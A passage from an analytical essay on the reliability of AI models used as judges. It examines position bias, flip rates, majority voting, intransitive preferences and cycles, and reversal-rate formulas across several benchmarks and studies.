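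High confidence in both orders also casts doubt on the claim that the judges failed to perceive the difference in relevance. As before, let d be the part of the logit gap due to the passages and b the bonus for being shown first. A probability of 0.95 corresponds to a logit gap of log 19, or about 2.94, so a judge that picks the first passage both times with more than 0.95 confidence must have b greater than 2.94 + |d|. This requires a large b, but d need not be near zero. If b is 5 and d is 2, the judge contradicts itself with over 0.95 confidence each time because the position bonus outweighs the difference in relevance, yet it still detects that difference, since without the bonus it would pick the better passage 88% of the time.

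The number of stable errors also suggests that most of these judges were not guessing. If a judge were guessing, it would pick the worse passage in both orders half as often as it contradicts itself. For Qwen-3-8B on the 2019 queries, that would be 23% of pairs, but it did so on only 4%. Only Llama-3.2-3B on the 2020 queries came close, with 12% expected and 10% observed.

Stable verdicts were also much more accurate here than on JudgeBench. When a judge picked the same passage in both orders, it was right 85% to 93% of the time, compared with 60% to 69% for the judges on JudgeBench. The two studies used different models, so the material may not explain the whole difference. Even so, a developer cannot assume that stable verdicts will be as accurate on one task as on another.

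### Fifty votes without a right answer

If a judge errs at random, a majority vote over several calls should help. Yagubyan used the 50 calls per pair to estimate how many votes a developer needs, with the majority verdict over all 50 as the reference.

| Number of votes | Match with the 50-call majority |
|---|---|
| 1 | 86.6% |
| 3 | about 90% |
| 11 | about 95% |
| 20 | about 97% |

The averages combine pairs that differ widely. For the 14 pairs with flip rates below 10%, three votes were enough to reach a 95% match. The other 15 pairs needed 15 votes to reach 90%, and 50 votes were not enough for 95%.

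Yagubyan calls the minority verdicts "incorrect outcomes" and estimates that a benchmark of 100 questions would contain about 14 of them per run. But the study has no independent right answers, so it cannot show that these verdicts are incorrect. The pairs were close by design, and the judges' scores for the two answers averaged 9.3 and 9.4 out of 10. If two answers are equally good, neither verdict is incorrect, and if one is better, the minority verdict may be the correct one.

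The table therefore measures how quickly a judge's votes converge on its own majority, which is useful to know but is not accuracy. Extra votes can make a judge more consistent but less accurate. If a fluent but false proof misleads a judge on 60% of calls, and the calls are independent, the majority verdict is wrong 75% of the time with 11 votes and 93% of the time with 51.

Yagubyan's results by question category also don't show whether a judge flips because it can't tell which answer is better or because the answers are nearly equal. Coding, writing and reasoning questions had the most flips, while knowledge, role-play and extraction questions had few. The reasoning flips could come from incapacity, since a false step is easy to miss, but the writing flips could just as well come from near-equality, since two different approaches may both succeed. Yagubyan describes the frequently flipping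 questions as "hard", but the study defined difficulty by the flip rate itself.

### Cases that are hard for AI judges but not for people

*Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (Cong, Hahn and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI judges struggle with the same cases as people. If they did, disagreement between human raters would show where not to trust a judge. Eight people and 17 open-weight models rated each of 1,600 news summaries from 1 to 5 for coherence, consistency with the source article, fluency and relevance.

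Cong and colleagues fitted a relative of the Bradley–Terry model separately to the human and AI ratings. In this model, the log-odds of a rating of k + 1 over a rating of k are

quality of the summary − severity of the rater − severity of the criterion − threshold between k and k + 1.

The model predicts a rating for every combination of rater, summary and criterion. Cong and colleagues treat a summary as hard to judge on a given criterion if its actual ratings are far from the predicted ones on average. This measure separates difficulty from low quality, since a plainly bad summary can be easy to rate.

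The people and the AI judges agreed moderately about quality (rank correlation 0.37) but hardly at all about which cases were hard (correlation 0.09). Model size and human expertise did not explain the difference. When Cong and colleagues compared only the three expert raters with the seven models of at least 7 billion parameters, the correlation rose to 0.69 for quality but stayed at 0.09 for difficulty.

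The mismatch depended heavily on the criterion. Cong and colleagues split the cases in each group at the median, so about half were hard for people and about half were hard for AI judges. Consistency was hard for the AI judges in 74.7% of cases and for people in 50.8%. Coherence was hard for the AI judges in 34.8% of cases and for people in 57.3%.

These figures show that consistency gives AI judges more trouble than the other criteria do. They do not show that AI judges disagree about consistency more than people do, because each group has its own median. The measure also reflects irregular ratings rather than errors, so a summary could count as easy even if all 17 models overlooked the same invented fact in it. Still, the result makes it harder to excuse a judge's instability on the ground that people also disagree about close pairs, because the judge may be struggling with cases that people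 find easy.

### Stable judges that are wrong

A judge that cannot tell good work from bad can still give stable verdicts. *SoundnessBench* (2026) tests whether models can tell sound research proposals from unsound ones. With the standard prompt, Llama-3.3-70B recognised 100% of the proposals that experts considered sound but only 5.4% of the unsound ones. Its average accuracy over the two classes was 52.7%, barely better than chance, yet a judge that approves nearly everything can rarely change its verdict on a second call.

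*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests models on comparing proposals for AI safety research, a field with no answer key. Ten researchers scored 135 model-written proposals from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The benchmark consists of 92 pairs of proposals that one researcher scored at least two points apart with strong confidence. Other researchers' scores agreed with that researcher's ranking an estimated 77% of the time. The best of the 19 models, Claude Fable 5, reached 60%, and most of the others were close to chance.

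Baig and colleagues also tested the models' stability by asking each for the probability that one proposal was better, then repeating the question with the proposals in the same order and in swapped order. On same-order repeats, Claude Opus 4.6 changed its probability by only about 3 percentage points on average, but it agreed with the researchers on 45% of pairs. Claude Haiku 4.5 changed its probability by about 10 points and agreed on 56%. With only 92 pairs, this difference in accuracy could be chance, but Opus 4.6's stability did not make it accurate. These shifts are not flip rates, because a change in probability changes the verdict only if it crosses 50%.

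Across all the models, those more sensitive to order tended to be less accurate, with a correlation of −0.46. Stability is therefore some evidence of competence, but sensitivity to order accounts for only about a fifth of the variation in accuracy.

Some errors were too regular to be guesses. In 18 of the pairs, both proposals addressed the same motivating question. When Baig and colleagues showed the models that question, Fable 5 agreed with the researchers on only 31% of these pairs, and 16 of the 19 models scored below 50%. The models were instructed not to focus on how well a proposal answered the question, but their explanations suggest that they often did. Hiding the question raised the accuracy of five leading models by an average of 17 points. Eighteen pairs is a small sample, and all the models judged the same ones, but the improvement suggests that the models could tell the proposals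 apart but applied the wrong criterion.

Strength on other tasks did not guarantee success either. Baig and colleagues point out that Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-sol were among the leading models on general tests of AI agents, yet they scored 51% and 48%. An accuracy score does not show whether a model would make the same errors on a second call. If it did, it would have a stable preference that the researchers don't share; otherwise, it would be closer to an unlucky guesser.

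The researchers' own disagreements make it harder to conclude that a model cannot judge the proposals. Before discussion and filtering, they agreed with one another only 53% of the time. Baig and colleagues used a model to classify the causes of 129 disagreements. In 17%, one researcher had misread a proposal, and in another 21%, the researchers weighed importance, tractability and novelty differently. A model that disagrees with the label because it weighs these criteria differently has not necessarily made a mistake.

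### Incapacity confined to some pairs or criteria

A defender of AI judges can accept these failures but attribute them to particular pairs, criteria or conditions rather than to the judge as a whole. TASTE partly supports this reply. On the 74 pairs whose proposals came from different questions, Fable 5 agreed with the researchers 69% of the time when it saw the questions, not far below the researchers' own 76%. A single accuracy figure of 60% does not show the difference between these pairs and the 18 on which the model did worse than chance.

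A judge's accuracy also depends on the prompt and the amount of effort. In *SoundnessBench*, a more aggressive prompt raised Llama-3.3-70B's recognition of unsound proposals from 5.4% to 55.6%, while its recognition of sound ones fell from 100% to 74.4%. Average accuracy rose to 65%, so accuracy under the first prompt understated what the model could detect. In *TASTE*, Fable 5 scored 48% at its lowest effort setting and 60% at its highest. A reader of *TASTE* objected that both the models and the human raters had too few resources to form a considered opinion. The raters, who were researchers, had only about ten minutes per proposal, including discussion.

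Locating the limits of a judge's ability is harder than showing that they exist. Choi, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, propose a way to separate sensitivity to the prompt from a more basic inability to judge. A model rates the same items under the original prompt and under versions with typing errors, extra line breaks or synonyms. A statistical model then estimates one underlying quality for each item, along with the uncertainty of that estimate, and gives

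reliability = variance of the estimated qualities / (variance of the estimated qualities + average squared uncertainty).

Choi and colleagues attribute the problem to the prompt if reliability is acceptable (above 0.7) but the ratings behave differently under different wordings, and to "fundamental model limitations" if reliability is low.

The second inference is premature because reliability also falls when the items are nearly equal: the qualities vary little, so the numerator shrinks. A set of essays of almost identical merit could therefore make a good judge look incapable. High reliability does not prove ability either, since a judge that always rewarded length could achieve it. To show that a judge can assess one criterion but not another, a developer needs items whose differences on each criterion are already known.

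## The view that no single ranking lies behind the verdicts

A third possibility is that the judge's verdicts don't come from any single ranking. More calls to the judge would then measure its verdicts more precisely but wouldn't reveal an order behind them. If the two answers are instead nearly equal, or the judge misses the difference between them, there may still be a correct ranking that a better judge could find.

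Verdicts can lack a single underlying ranking in two ways. The judge may apply one fixed rule that produces cyclic preferences, or it may follow a consistent ranking within each call but switch rankings between calls.

### A fixed rule that leads to a cycle

Tversky (1969), in *Intransitivity of Preferences*, imagined an employer who cares most about applicants' intelligence but knows that test scores are unreliable. The employer treats scores within 3 points of each other as equal and picks the more experienced applicant. The employer may give up a point or two on the test with each choice, which seems negligible, but over several choices the loss becomes too large to ignore.

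The cyclic judge among the five invented ones used this kind of rule, with accuracy first, brevity second and a threshold of two points. Here are its three answers again, with their lengths.

| Answer | Accuracy | Length |
|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 100 words |
| B | 7 | 200 words |
| C | 8 | 300 words |

The judge picks B over C because B is 100 words shorter and only one point less accurate. It picks A over B for the same reason. But it picks C over A, because A is two points less accurate than C and that loss outweighs the 200 words saved.

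A judge can produce a cycle even if it counts every difference, however small. Suppose it scores each difference and adds up the scores. A lead in accuracy is worth the square of the lead (1 for one point, 4 for two), and every 100 words saved is worth 1.5. A is 100 words shorter than B but one point less accurate, so A beats B by 1.5 to 1. B beats C by the same score for the same reason. C is two points more accurate than A but 200 words longer, so C beats A by 4 to 3.

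Tversky proved a general result about rules of this kind, which compare options attribute by attribute and add up the advantages. With three or more attributes, such a rule avoids cycles only if each advantage is proportional to the difference on that attribute. With two attributes, the functions that convert differences into advantages must be the same, apart from a change of units. In the example, one function is quadratic and the other linear, so some set of answers had to produce a cycle. If every advantage is proportional to the difference, the rule is equivalent to comparing the answers' total scores.

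Tversky expected people to score each option separately when they see the options one after another, and to compare options attribute by attribute when they see the attributes one after another. If language models behave similarly, prompting a judge to compare answers on accuracy, then clarity, then style should produce more cycles than prompting it for an overall verdict.

Tversky looked for cycles in people by offering students pairs of gambles from a series in which each gamble had a slightly higher prize and slightly worse odds than the one before. Eight of 18 students showed signs of a cycle in a preliminary session and went on to make each choice 20 times. One of them picked the higher prize 75% to 85% of the time when the gambles were neighbours in the series, but picked the better odds 85% of the time when choosing between the first and last gambles. The majority choices of six of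 the eight students violated weak stochastic transitivity, and the violation was statistically significant for five of them.

These cycles were less common when the odds of the gambles were further apart. In a separate group of 36 students, 13 met the criterion for a cycle with the original gambles, but only six did with the more widely spaced ones. Birnbaum (2010) later reported that very few people showed the cycles predicted by a variant of the threshold rule.

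### A ranking that changes between calls

The eighteenth-century mathematician Condorcet showed that majority votes can form a cycle even if every voter has a consistent ranking. A single judge that picks one of three criteria at random in each call can produce the same kind of cycle in its majority verdicts over many calls.

| Criterion drawn | Ranking | A over B | B over C | C over A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
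| Accuracy | A, B, C | yes | yes | no |
| Clarity | B, C, A | no | yes | yes |
| Brevity | C, A, B | yes | no | yes |

If the judge is equally likely to use each of the three criteria, it picks A over B two thirds of the time, and likewise B over C and C over A. The majority verdicts form a cycle, although the judge does not use a cyclic ranking in any call.

*Transitivity of Preferences* (Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober, 2011) illustrates this with a story. A student offers an adviser two of three meeting places at a time and finds that the adviser's choices form exactly this cycle. The adviser teaches in a different building on each of three days and always picks the nearer place, so the preferences vary between days but are consistent on any given day.

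The story is an objection to Tversky's definition of preference, under which a person prefers whichever option they choose more than half the time. By that definition the adviser is intransitive. Regenwetter and colleagues therefore argue that a violation of weak stochastic transitivity doesn't establish intransitive preferences. They re-examined Tversky's data and data from more than 20 other studies, and found that many of the data sets fit a mixture of consistent rankings.

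However, a mixture of rankings can't explain every pattern. No ranking can put A over B, B over C and C over A, so no row of the table has three yeses, and the three rates can add up to at most 200%. If a judge's true rates are all 80%, they add up to 240%, and no mixture of rankings can produce them.

Some records exceed the limit even though they contain no cycle. The student in the story considers switching to another adviser, who picks A over B 90% of the time, B over C 90% of the time and A over C 70% of the time. This adviser usually follows the order A, B, C, which looks more sensible than a cycle, but still picks C over A 30% of the time. The rates for A over B, B over C and C over A add up to 210%, which is above the 200% limit, so the adviser cannot be choosing from a mixture of rankings.

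The frequency of cycles also depends on how long a ranking lasts. If the judge in the table keeps one criterion for all three pairs, its verdicts never form a cycle. If it draws a new criterion for each pair, they form a cycle a third of the time (8/27 in one direction and 1/27 in the other). Coin tosses would produce cycles a quarter of the time, so a high count of cycles in single verdicts does not indicate a fixed cyclic rule.

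### Ties, position and cycles in AlpacaEval

Most of the transitivity violations that Xu and colleagues found in AlpacaEval involved ties rather than cycles. The researchers recorded a tie if the judge's average preference lay between 47.5% and 52.5%. With ties allowed, the three comparisons among A, B and C have 27 possible combinations of results. Fourteen of these break transitivity. Two are cycles, and the other twelve include at least one tie, such as when A ties with B and B ties with C but A beats C.

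An appendix repeats the analysis without the band for ties, which leaves practically nothing but cycles.

| Models compared | GPT-4-Turbo: all violations | GPT-4-Turbo: cycles | GPT-3.5-Turbo: all violations | GPT-3.5-Turbo: cycles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three far apart | 3.98% | 0.25% | 21.37% | 1.12% |
| Best far ahead, other two close | 5.96% | 1.24% | 22.48% | 0.25% |
| Best two close, third far behind | 3.98% | 0.99% | 22.86% | 1.86% |
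| All three close | 8.45% | 2.86% | 20.87% | 1.99% |

GPT-4-Turbo produced cycles on about 23 of 805 instructions when the models it was judging were close, and on two when they were far apart. Either a threshold rule or ordinary noise could explain this, since both have the most effect when answers are similar.

Removing the ties eliminated over 90% of GPT-3.5-Turbo's violations. Its position bias was so strong that averaging the two orders left many preferences near 50%. Xu and colleagues suggest that its remaining preferences followed another fixed bias, such as favoring longer answers. A judge that always picks the longer answer is perfectly transitive, so a low rate of cycles doesn't show that a judge's verdicts are good.

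They also measured softer departures from transitivity. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the win rates for two of the three pairs determine the rate for the third. Their measure compares this predicted rate with the judge's actual rate, so it tests whether the judge fits the model, not whether a ranking exists. If A beats B and B beats C 90% of the time, the model predicts that A beats C 98.8% of the time. A judge that picks A over C only 90% of the time departs from the prediction, but its verdicts still fit the ranking A, B, C.

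The order in which the judge sees the answers explains much of the remaining evidence. When GPT-4-Turbo compared three closely matched models, it kept the same preference in both orders on all three pairs for 217 instructions, and only one of these violated transitivity. Of the other 588 instructions, 67 did. Xu and colleagues conclude that position bias is not the only cause and that the judge's own criteria can work like rock-paper-scissors. One case in 217 is weak support for that. But position bias may not have caused all 67 of the other violations, because order tends to matter most when the answers are close, and close answers make violations more likely anyway.

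Asking GPT-4-Turbo to reason before its verdict raised the number of instructions unaffected by order from 217 to 301, but it also raised violations from 68 to 153 and cycles from 23 to 47. Only one of the 153 violations was among those 301 instructions. Reasoning therefore made the judge less sensitive to order and its verdicts harder to fit into a ranking, but it did not produce more cycles that survive an order swap. A checklist of criteria for each instruction reduced violations only from 68 to 64 and left cycles at 23.

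### Rankings that depend on the baseline

Xu and colleagues also ranked 20 models by their win rates against a baseline, using each model as the baseline in turn. Only 20% of the models kept the same position in all 20 rankings. On average, two rankings agreed on the positions of 61% of the models. A cycle among whole models appeared only when the judge compared each pair of answers once, in a random order, instead of in both orders with the results averaged.

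A ranking can change with the baseline even when the preferences contain no cycle. Win rates give the same ranking against every baseline, apart from ties, if they satisfy strong stochastic transitivity. Under this condition, if A beats B at least half the time and B beats C at least half the time, A's win rate against C must be at least the larger of those two rates. Win rates can violate this condition and still give a clear majority order. Suppose A beats B 60% of the time, B beats C 80% of the time and A beats C 70% of the time. The majority order is A, B, C, but B ranks above A when C is the baseline.

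Xu and colleagues attribute the changes to the judge's intransitive verdicts on individual instructions, but averaging over instructions could cause them by itself. Suppose a judge ranks three models A, B, C on one prompt, B, C, A on another and C, A, B on a third. The judge is consistent on each prompt, but averaged over all three, A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, which is Condorcet's cycle. Dependence on the baseline is therefore a flaw in a leaderboard, but only weak evidence that the judge is inconsistent on individual prompts.

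Comparing every pair of models and fitting Bradley–Terry scores removes the dependence on a baseline. This raised the rank correlation with human votes on Chatbot Arena from 95.0% to 96.4% after adjustment for answer length. A single ranking evidently summarized these 20 models well, though it may have faults on individual prompts.

### Contradictions among six answers

Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, looked for disorder in larger groups of answers. Their benchmark, SAGE, has 650 questions with six answers each, and a judge compares all 15 pairs in both orders. In the easy set, the answers come from six models of very different ability. In the hard set, Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote all six.

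One measure is the share of pairs on which the two orders give contradictory verdicts. The other is the smallest number of the 30 verdicts that must change for the rest to fit a ranking that allows ties. The table gives both measures for three of the 13 judges and for a group of graduate students who judged a sample of 50 questions.

| Judge | Easy: contradictory pairs | Easy: changes needed | Hard: contradictory pairs | Hard: changes needed |
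|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7.2% | 1.09 | 25.0% | 4.08 |
| GPT-5-Chat | 14.3% | 2.16 | 43.6% | 6.70 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 22.1% | 3.41 | 57.3% | 8.87 |
| Graduate students | 14.5% | 2.24 | 33.2% | 6.52 |

The number of changes mostly reflects contradictory pairs, which the other measure already counts, rather than cycles. Each contradictory pair needs at least one change, regardless of the verdicts on other pairs. Gemini 2.5 Pro contradicted itself on 25% of the 15 pairs in the hard set, which accounts for 3.75 of its 4.08 changes. Across the 13 judges, contradictory pairs account for 89% to 98% of the changes in the hard set. The small remainder may understate the number of cycles, since a repair can keep whichever of two contradictory verdicts avoids a cycle. Even so, the high scores mainly reflect sensitivity to order and random variation.

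The students' contradictory pairs account for only 76% of their changes. Different students saw the two orders of each pair, so the results mix several people's rankings. Mixing rankings would be expected to add disorder, so the extra disorder doesn't mean that any one student's preferences were cyclic.

Feng, Wang and colleagues attribute much of the judges' inconsistency to "situational preference", meaning that a judge changes its criteria from one pair of answers to another. To test this, they had a model write one rubric for each question and apply it to every pair. The number of contradictory pairs fell by 16.1%, and the number of changes needed fell by 11.0%.

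This is the most direct evidence for shifting criteria, but part of it fits that explanation poorly. If contradictory pairs make up at least 89% of the changes, a 16.1% fall in contradictions should by itself have reduced the changes by at least 14%. The changes fell by less, so the disorder that contradictions do not explain seems to have grown. A fixed rubric should have reduced that disorder most if the judge's criteria had been shifting between pairs. The rubric may have helped in another way, for example by making the judge read more carefully.

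Judges with more disordered verdicts also tended to make more errors on a subset of questions with known labels (the rank correlation between changes needed and errors was 0.88). Incapacity fits this result better than a conflict between equally legitimate criteria does, at least as an explanation of why some judges do worse than others.

### Cycles and repeat runs in housing and triage

*Can LLMs Rank?* (Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues, 2026) separates two kinds of reliability, consistency within a run and consistency between runs, that resemble the two versions of this view. A judge that always gives the same cyclic verdicts is consistent only between runs, while one that picks a random ranking at the start of each run and keeps to it is consistent only within a run.

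For consistency within a run, they count the triples of cases that form a cycle and calculate

ζ = 1 − (number of cycles) / (largest possible number of cycles).

When there are many cases, ζ is close to 1 − 4r, where r is the share of triples that are cyclic. A judge that decides each comparison by coin toss has an r of one quarter and a ζ near zero. Kendall's τ measures agreement between runs. It is 1 if two rankings are identical and zero if they agree no more than expected by chance.

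Three small open-weight models compared households seeking help with homelessness and patients in an emergency department. The results for 698 families follow, with r calculated from ζ.

| Model | ζ | Cyclic triples | τ between runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 0.867 | 3.3% | 0.880 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 0.815 | 4.6% | 0.885 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.793 | 5.2% | 0.930 |

Qwen produced the most cycles but the most stable ranking, so neither measure can replace the other. The contrast was weaker elsewhere, as in the emergency department data, where ζ ranged from 0.819 to 0.900 but all three models had a τ between 0.895 and 0.897.

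We can't tell from these figures which version of the view applies. Each run compared a random 40% of the pairs, once each and in a random order, so noise and position bias could have produced the cycles. A judge that redraws its ranking at every call would produce cycles within a run, as the judge with three criteria did, unlike a judge that keeps one ranking for the whole run.

Pokharel and colleagues found that the share of cyclic triples stayed roughly constant as the number of cases grew. In a Bradley–Terry model with equally spaced scores, the share should fall towards zero, because most triples in a long list contain cases that are far apart. They therefore draw the stronger conclusion that the judges' errors do not depend on distance in the way Bradley–Terry predicts. But they varied the number of cases by taking random subsets of one list. A random subset has the same expected share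 of cyclic triples as the full list, whatever the judge is like, so the comparison can't count against Bradley–Terry.

### Whether a cycle is a fault

The classic argument against cyclic preferences is the money pump. Suppose someone prefers B to A, C to B and A to C. They should be willing to pay a little to exchange A for B, then B for C, then C for A, which leaves them with A again and less money.

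The money-pump argument also applies to systems that act on a judge's verdicts, even though the judge itself has no money to lose. A program that keeps replacing a draft with whichever version the judge prefers could cycle through the same versions forever, using computation without improving the draft. In a knockout contest between three answers, the winner would depend on which two were compared first. Tversky considered this an undesirable property of any decision rule, whether or not anyone exploits it.

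Yet Tversky doubted that cyclic choices are necessarily irrational. Comparing complicated options takes effort, and a shortcut that ignores small differences may give good results most of the time. When the experimenter explained the threshold rule to one student whose choices had been cyclic, the student called it "a reasonable way to make choices". This defence depends on the options not being designed to exploit the shortcut. That condition is less safe to assume for an AI judge, because training another model to score well with the judge is a systematic search for answers that exploit its rule.

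Another defence is that some questions involve several legitimate criteria and no agreed way to combine them. Pokharel and colleagues give a real example from homelessness services. Policies often require caseworkers to put the most vulnerable households first, but caseworkers are assessed on outcomes that favour the households that would benefit most. If the two criteria put a pair of households in opposite orders, a judge may have no basis for a single ranking. This is closer to incomparability than to a cycle, because two equally weighted criteria produce a deadlock. With three criteria and majority rule, Condorcet's cycle becomes possible.

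This defence justifies refusing to rank more than it justifies the verdicts. A household's place in the queue would still depend on how the software happened to resolve the cycles, which Pokharel and colleagues regard as unfair in itself. The money pump is also a weaker objection to a judge whose ranking changes. Someone whose tastes change may pay for a series of exchanges and end up where they began, but each exchange gave them what they wanted at the time. The better objection to such a judge is that nobody chose the criterion it used in a particular call.

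### Evidence that would support each version

To show that a judge follows a fixed cyclic rule, researchers would need to see it pick A over B, B over C and C over A on most repeated calls, in both orders. The three rates should add up to clearly more than 200% after allowing for sampling error. The single violation among GPT-4-Turbo's 217 stable instructions might qualify, but two calls per order are too few to tell.

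A cycle would be more convincing if researchers had predicted it. Tversky warned that consistent cycles are unlikely to appear unless researchers use a model of the choice process to construct the options. The answers in AlpacaEval and SAGE were ordinary model outputs. A better test would use a series of answers, each slightly more accurate and slightly longer than the last. If the judge follows a threshold rule, it should prefer the shorter of any two neighbouring answers, but prefer the last answer to the first because it is more accurate. The cycle should disappear once the steps in accuracy exceed the threshold.

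If the judge's ranking changes, its verdicts on one pair should vary between identical calls, and its written reasoning should stress accuracy when it picks one answer and brevity when it picks the other. Written reasons may not reflect what determined the verdict, so researchers would also need to tell the judge which criterion to use. Shifting criteria are a good explanation if the judge becomes steady when told to consider only accuracy, and equally steady but with a different ranking when told to consider only brevity. If its verdicts still flip under a single criterion, shifting criteria cannot fully explain the instability. The answers may be nearly equal on that criterion, or the judge may be unable to assess it.

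## Tests that change the order, the layout or the answer options

A judge's verdicts may be unstable because the answers are nearly equal in quality, because the judge can't tell which is better, or because the answers have no single ranking. These explanations all concern the content of the answers, but a verdict can also depend on how the prompt presents them. The order of the answers, the position of the source text and the list of permitted replies don't affect which answer is better, so a developer can change each one and check whether the winner changes.

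### The 50% ceiling on noisy reversals

Suppose a judge has a preferred answer and picks it with probability p on every call, regardless of order. It reverses itself if it picks its preferred answer in only one of the two orders. This can happen in two ways, each with probability p(1 − p), so

reversal rate = 2p(1 − p) = 1/2 − 2(p − 1/2)².

The rate peaks at 50%, when p is one half. It cannot exceed 50% even if p differs from pair to pair, because the overall rate is then an average of rates that are each at most 50%.

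Now suppose the judge ignores the answers and picks whichever comes first with probability q. It reverses itself if it picks the same slot both times, so

reversal rate = q² + (1 − q)² = 1/2 + 2(q − 1/2)².

This rate is never below 50%. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) uses both formulas to interpret the verdicts of four open-weight judges, which each compared 1,164 pairs of answers in both orders. Gemma 2 reversed its verdict on 78.8% of pairs, Yi 1.5 on 53.4%, Llama 3.1 on 47.3% and Qwen 2.5 on 42.1%.

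Noise around a fixed preference cannot explain Gemma's rate. If Gemma's choices did not depend on the answers at all, its rate would imply a probability q of 0.88 of choosing the first slot. A q of 0.12 fits equally well, but the four judges together chose the first slot more often. The same calculation gives 0.63 for Yi.

A rate below 50% is harder to interpret. Qwen's 42.1% fits a noisy judge that picks its preferred answer 70% of the time, but it also fits a noiseless judge that always picks whichever answer comes first on 42.1% of pairs and picks the same answer in either order on the rest. Awuni and colleagues conclude that the rate alone is not enough to distinguish noise from a milder position bias.

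A rate above 50% does not show that the judge ignores content either. Li (2025), in *Estimating the Error of Large Language Models at Pairwise Text Comparison*, gives a more general formula. Let e₁ be the probability that the judge picks the worse answer when the better one comes first, and e₂ the probability when the better one comes second. Then

reversal rate = e₁(1 − e₂) + e₂(1 − e₁) = 1/2 − (1 − 2e₁)(1 − 2e₂) / 2.

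The noise formula applies when e₁ and e₂ are equal, and the slot formula applies when they add up to 1. The reversal rate exceeds 50% only if one error probability is above one half and the other is below it, which means the judge usually picks the same slot in both orders. A judge that picks the better answer 95% of the time when it comes first and 20% of the time when it comes second reverses itself on 77% of pairs. This judge still responds to quality, because a judge that picked the first slot 95% of the time regardless of content would pick the better answer only 5% of the time when it came second.

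Li tested six chatbots on texts ranging from advertising slogans to academic abstracts and found that e₁ and e₂ were generally similar, so strong position bias is not universal. But Li's method assumes that one text in every pair is better, which is doubtful for some of the material, such as the paragraphs of made-up words.

### Which slot the reversals favour

The direction of the reversals can distinguish noise from position bias even when the reversal rate doesn't. If a judge has a fixed preference with some noise, it is as likely to pick the first slot in both orders as the second, since each outcome has probability p(1 − p), where p is the probability that it picks a given answer. A position bias makes one of these outcomes more common.

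Awuni and colleagues report the share of first-slot verdicts only for the four judges together. The judges reversed themselves on 55.4% of pairs and were consistent on 44.6%. A consistent pair gives the first slot one of its two verdicts, and a reversal in favour of the first slot gives it both. If every reversal had favoured the first slot, that slot would have won 55.4% + 22.3% = 77.7% of verdicts. The reported share is 77.8%, which implies that nearly all the reversals favoured the first slot.

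Nearly all the reversals therefore favoured the first slot. This must be true of Qwen's and Llama's reversals too, because each judge supplied a quarter of the pairs. If Qwen's reversals had been noise, half of them would have favoured the second slot, and the overall share of first-slot verdicts would have been at most about 72%. By the same calculation, the value of 0.63 for Yi is doubtful, because it would mean that Yi picked the second slot twice on 14% of pairs. More likely, position decided some of Yi's pairs and content decided the others.

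Other judges favour the second slot. *BayesJudge* (2026) counted comparisons of news summaries in which the verdict depended on order. Claude Haiku 4.5 picked the second slot in both orders in 794 comparisons and the first slot in both orders in one. The counts were 273 and 27 for GPT-4o-mini, and 68 and 38 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which was much closer to an even split. *LLMAdBench* (2026), a benchmark on advertising in AI answers, estimated the slot preferences of eight judges under two conditions. Only GPT-5.4 had no clear preference in either condition. Most of the others leaned towards the second slot, but Llama-4-Maverick leaned towards the first.

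Graded verdicts can reveal a preference for content that a reversal hides. *The Format is the Filter* (2026) codes a verdict as +2 if the judge calls the first answer much better, +1 if slightly better, 0 for a tie, and −1 or −2 if it prefers the second. With d again as the judge's preference for answer A and b as its bonus for the first slot, the verdict is b + d when A comes first and b − d when A comes second, so

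d = (verdict with A first − verdict with A second) / 2 and b = (verdict with A first + verdict with A second) / 2.

Suppose a judge calls the first answer much better when A comes first, and slightly better when B comes first. Its choice changes with the order, but d is 0.5, so it leans towards A overall. The calculation treats the steps of the scale as equal and can be distorted at the ends, where a judge can't express a stronger preference. Of three judges examined in this way, Nemotron mostly favoured whichever answer came first. DeepSeek and Qwen slightly favoured the second answer, but their verdicts still tracked quality.

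An order swap may also miss position bias if it is run only on very unequal pairs. *Pinned and Still Unstable* checked for position bias only with two models of clearly different strength, and it acknowledges that a consistent preference for the better model could have hidden a small position effect on near-tied pairs, where the verdicts were least stable.

A judge can pass the order swap without judging by quality. The main finding of Awuni and colleagues is that judges favour answers from their own model family. Each family's answers received 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points more support from the judge in that family than from the other three judges. Averaging over both orders cancels a position bonus but not this preference.

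### Moving the source text

Zarei and colleagues varied both the layout of the prompt and the order of the answers. Four open-weight models summarised 200 science articles from the *Guardian*, and four judges compared the summaries in pairs. In the original drafts, the longer summary won about 74% of the comparisons that produced a winner. The researchers therefore had each model redraft its summary until the word count was within 10% of a target, set at a tenth of the article's length. The longer summary then won about 57%.

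Each judge compared 1,200 pairs of these length-matched summaries in both orders, with the article either before or after the summaries, and had to name a winner. Reversal rates ranged from 24% to 53%. The table divides the reversals by the slot the judge picked both times. Its last column shows how often two identical calls disagreed, measured on 50 of the articles, with the article placed after the summaries.

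| Judge | Article first: first slot twice | Article first: second slot twice | Article last: first slot twice | Article last: second slot twice | Identical calls that disagree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 52.3% | 1.0% | 7.2% | 25.5% | 4.1% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 10.7% | 17.3% | 10.2% | 35.8% | 1.6% |
| GPT-5-mini | 15.4% | 11.7% | 8.4% | 40.2% | 12.8% |
| GPT-OSS-120b | 19.3% | 5.9% | 11.3% | 12.3% | 14.9% |

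In seven of the eight settings, the judge favoured the summary next to the article, although the margin for GPT-OSS-120b with the article last was only one point. DeepSeek-V3.1 changed most between layouts. Its reversals favoured the first slot 52 to 1 with the article first, and the second slot by more than three to one with the article last. A developer therefore cannot measure a judge's position bias under one layout and use that measurement to correct for bias under another.

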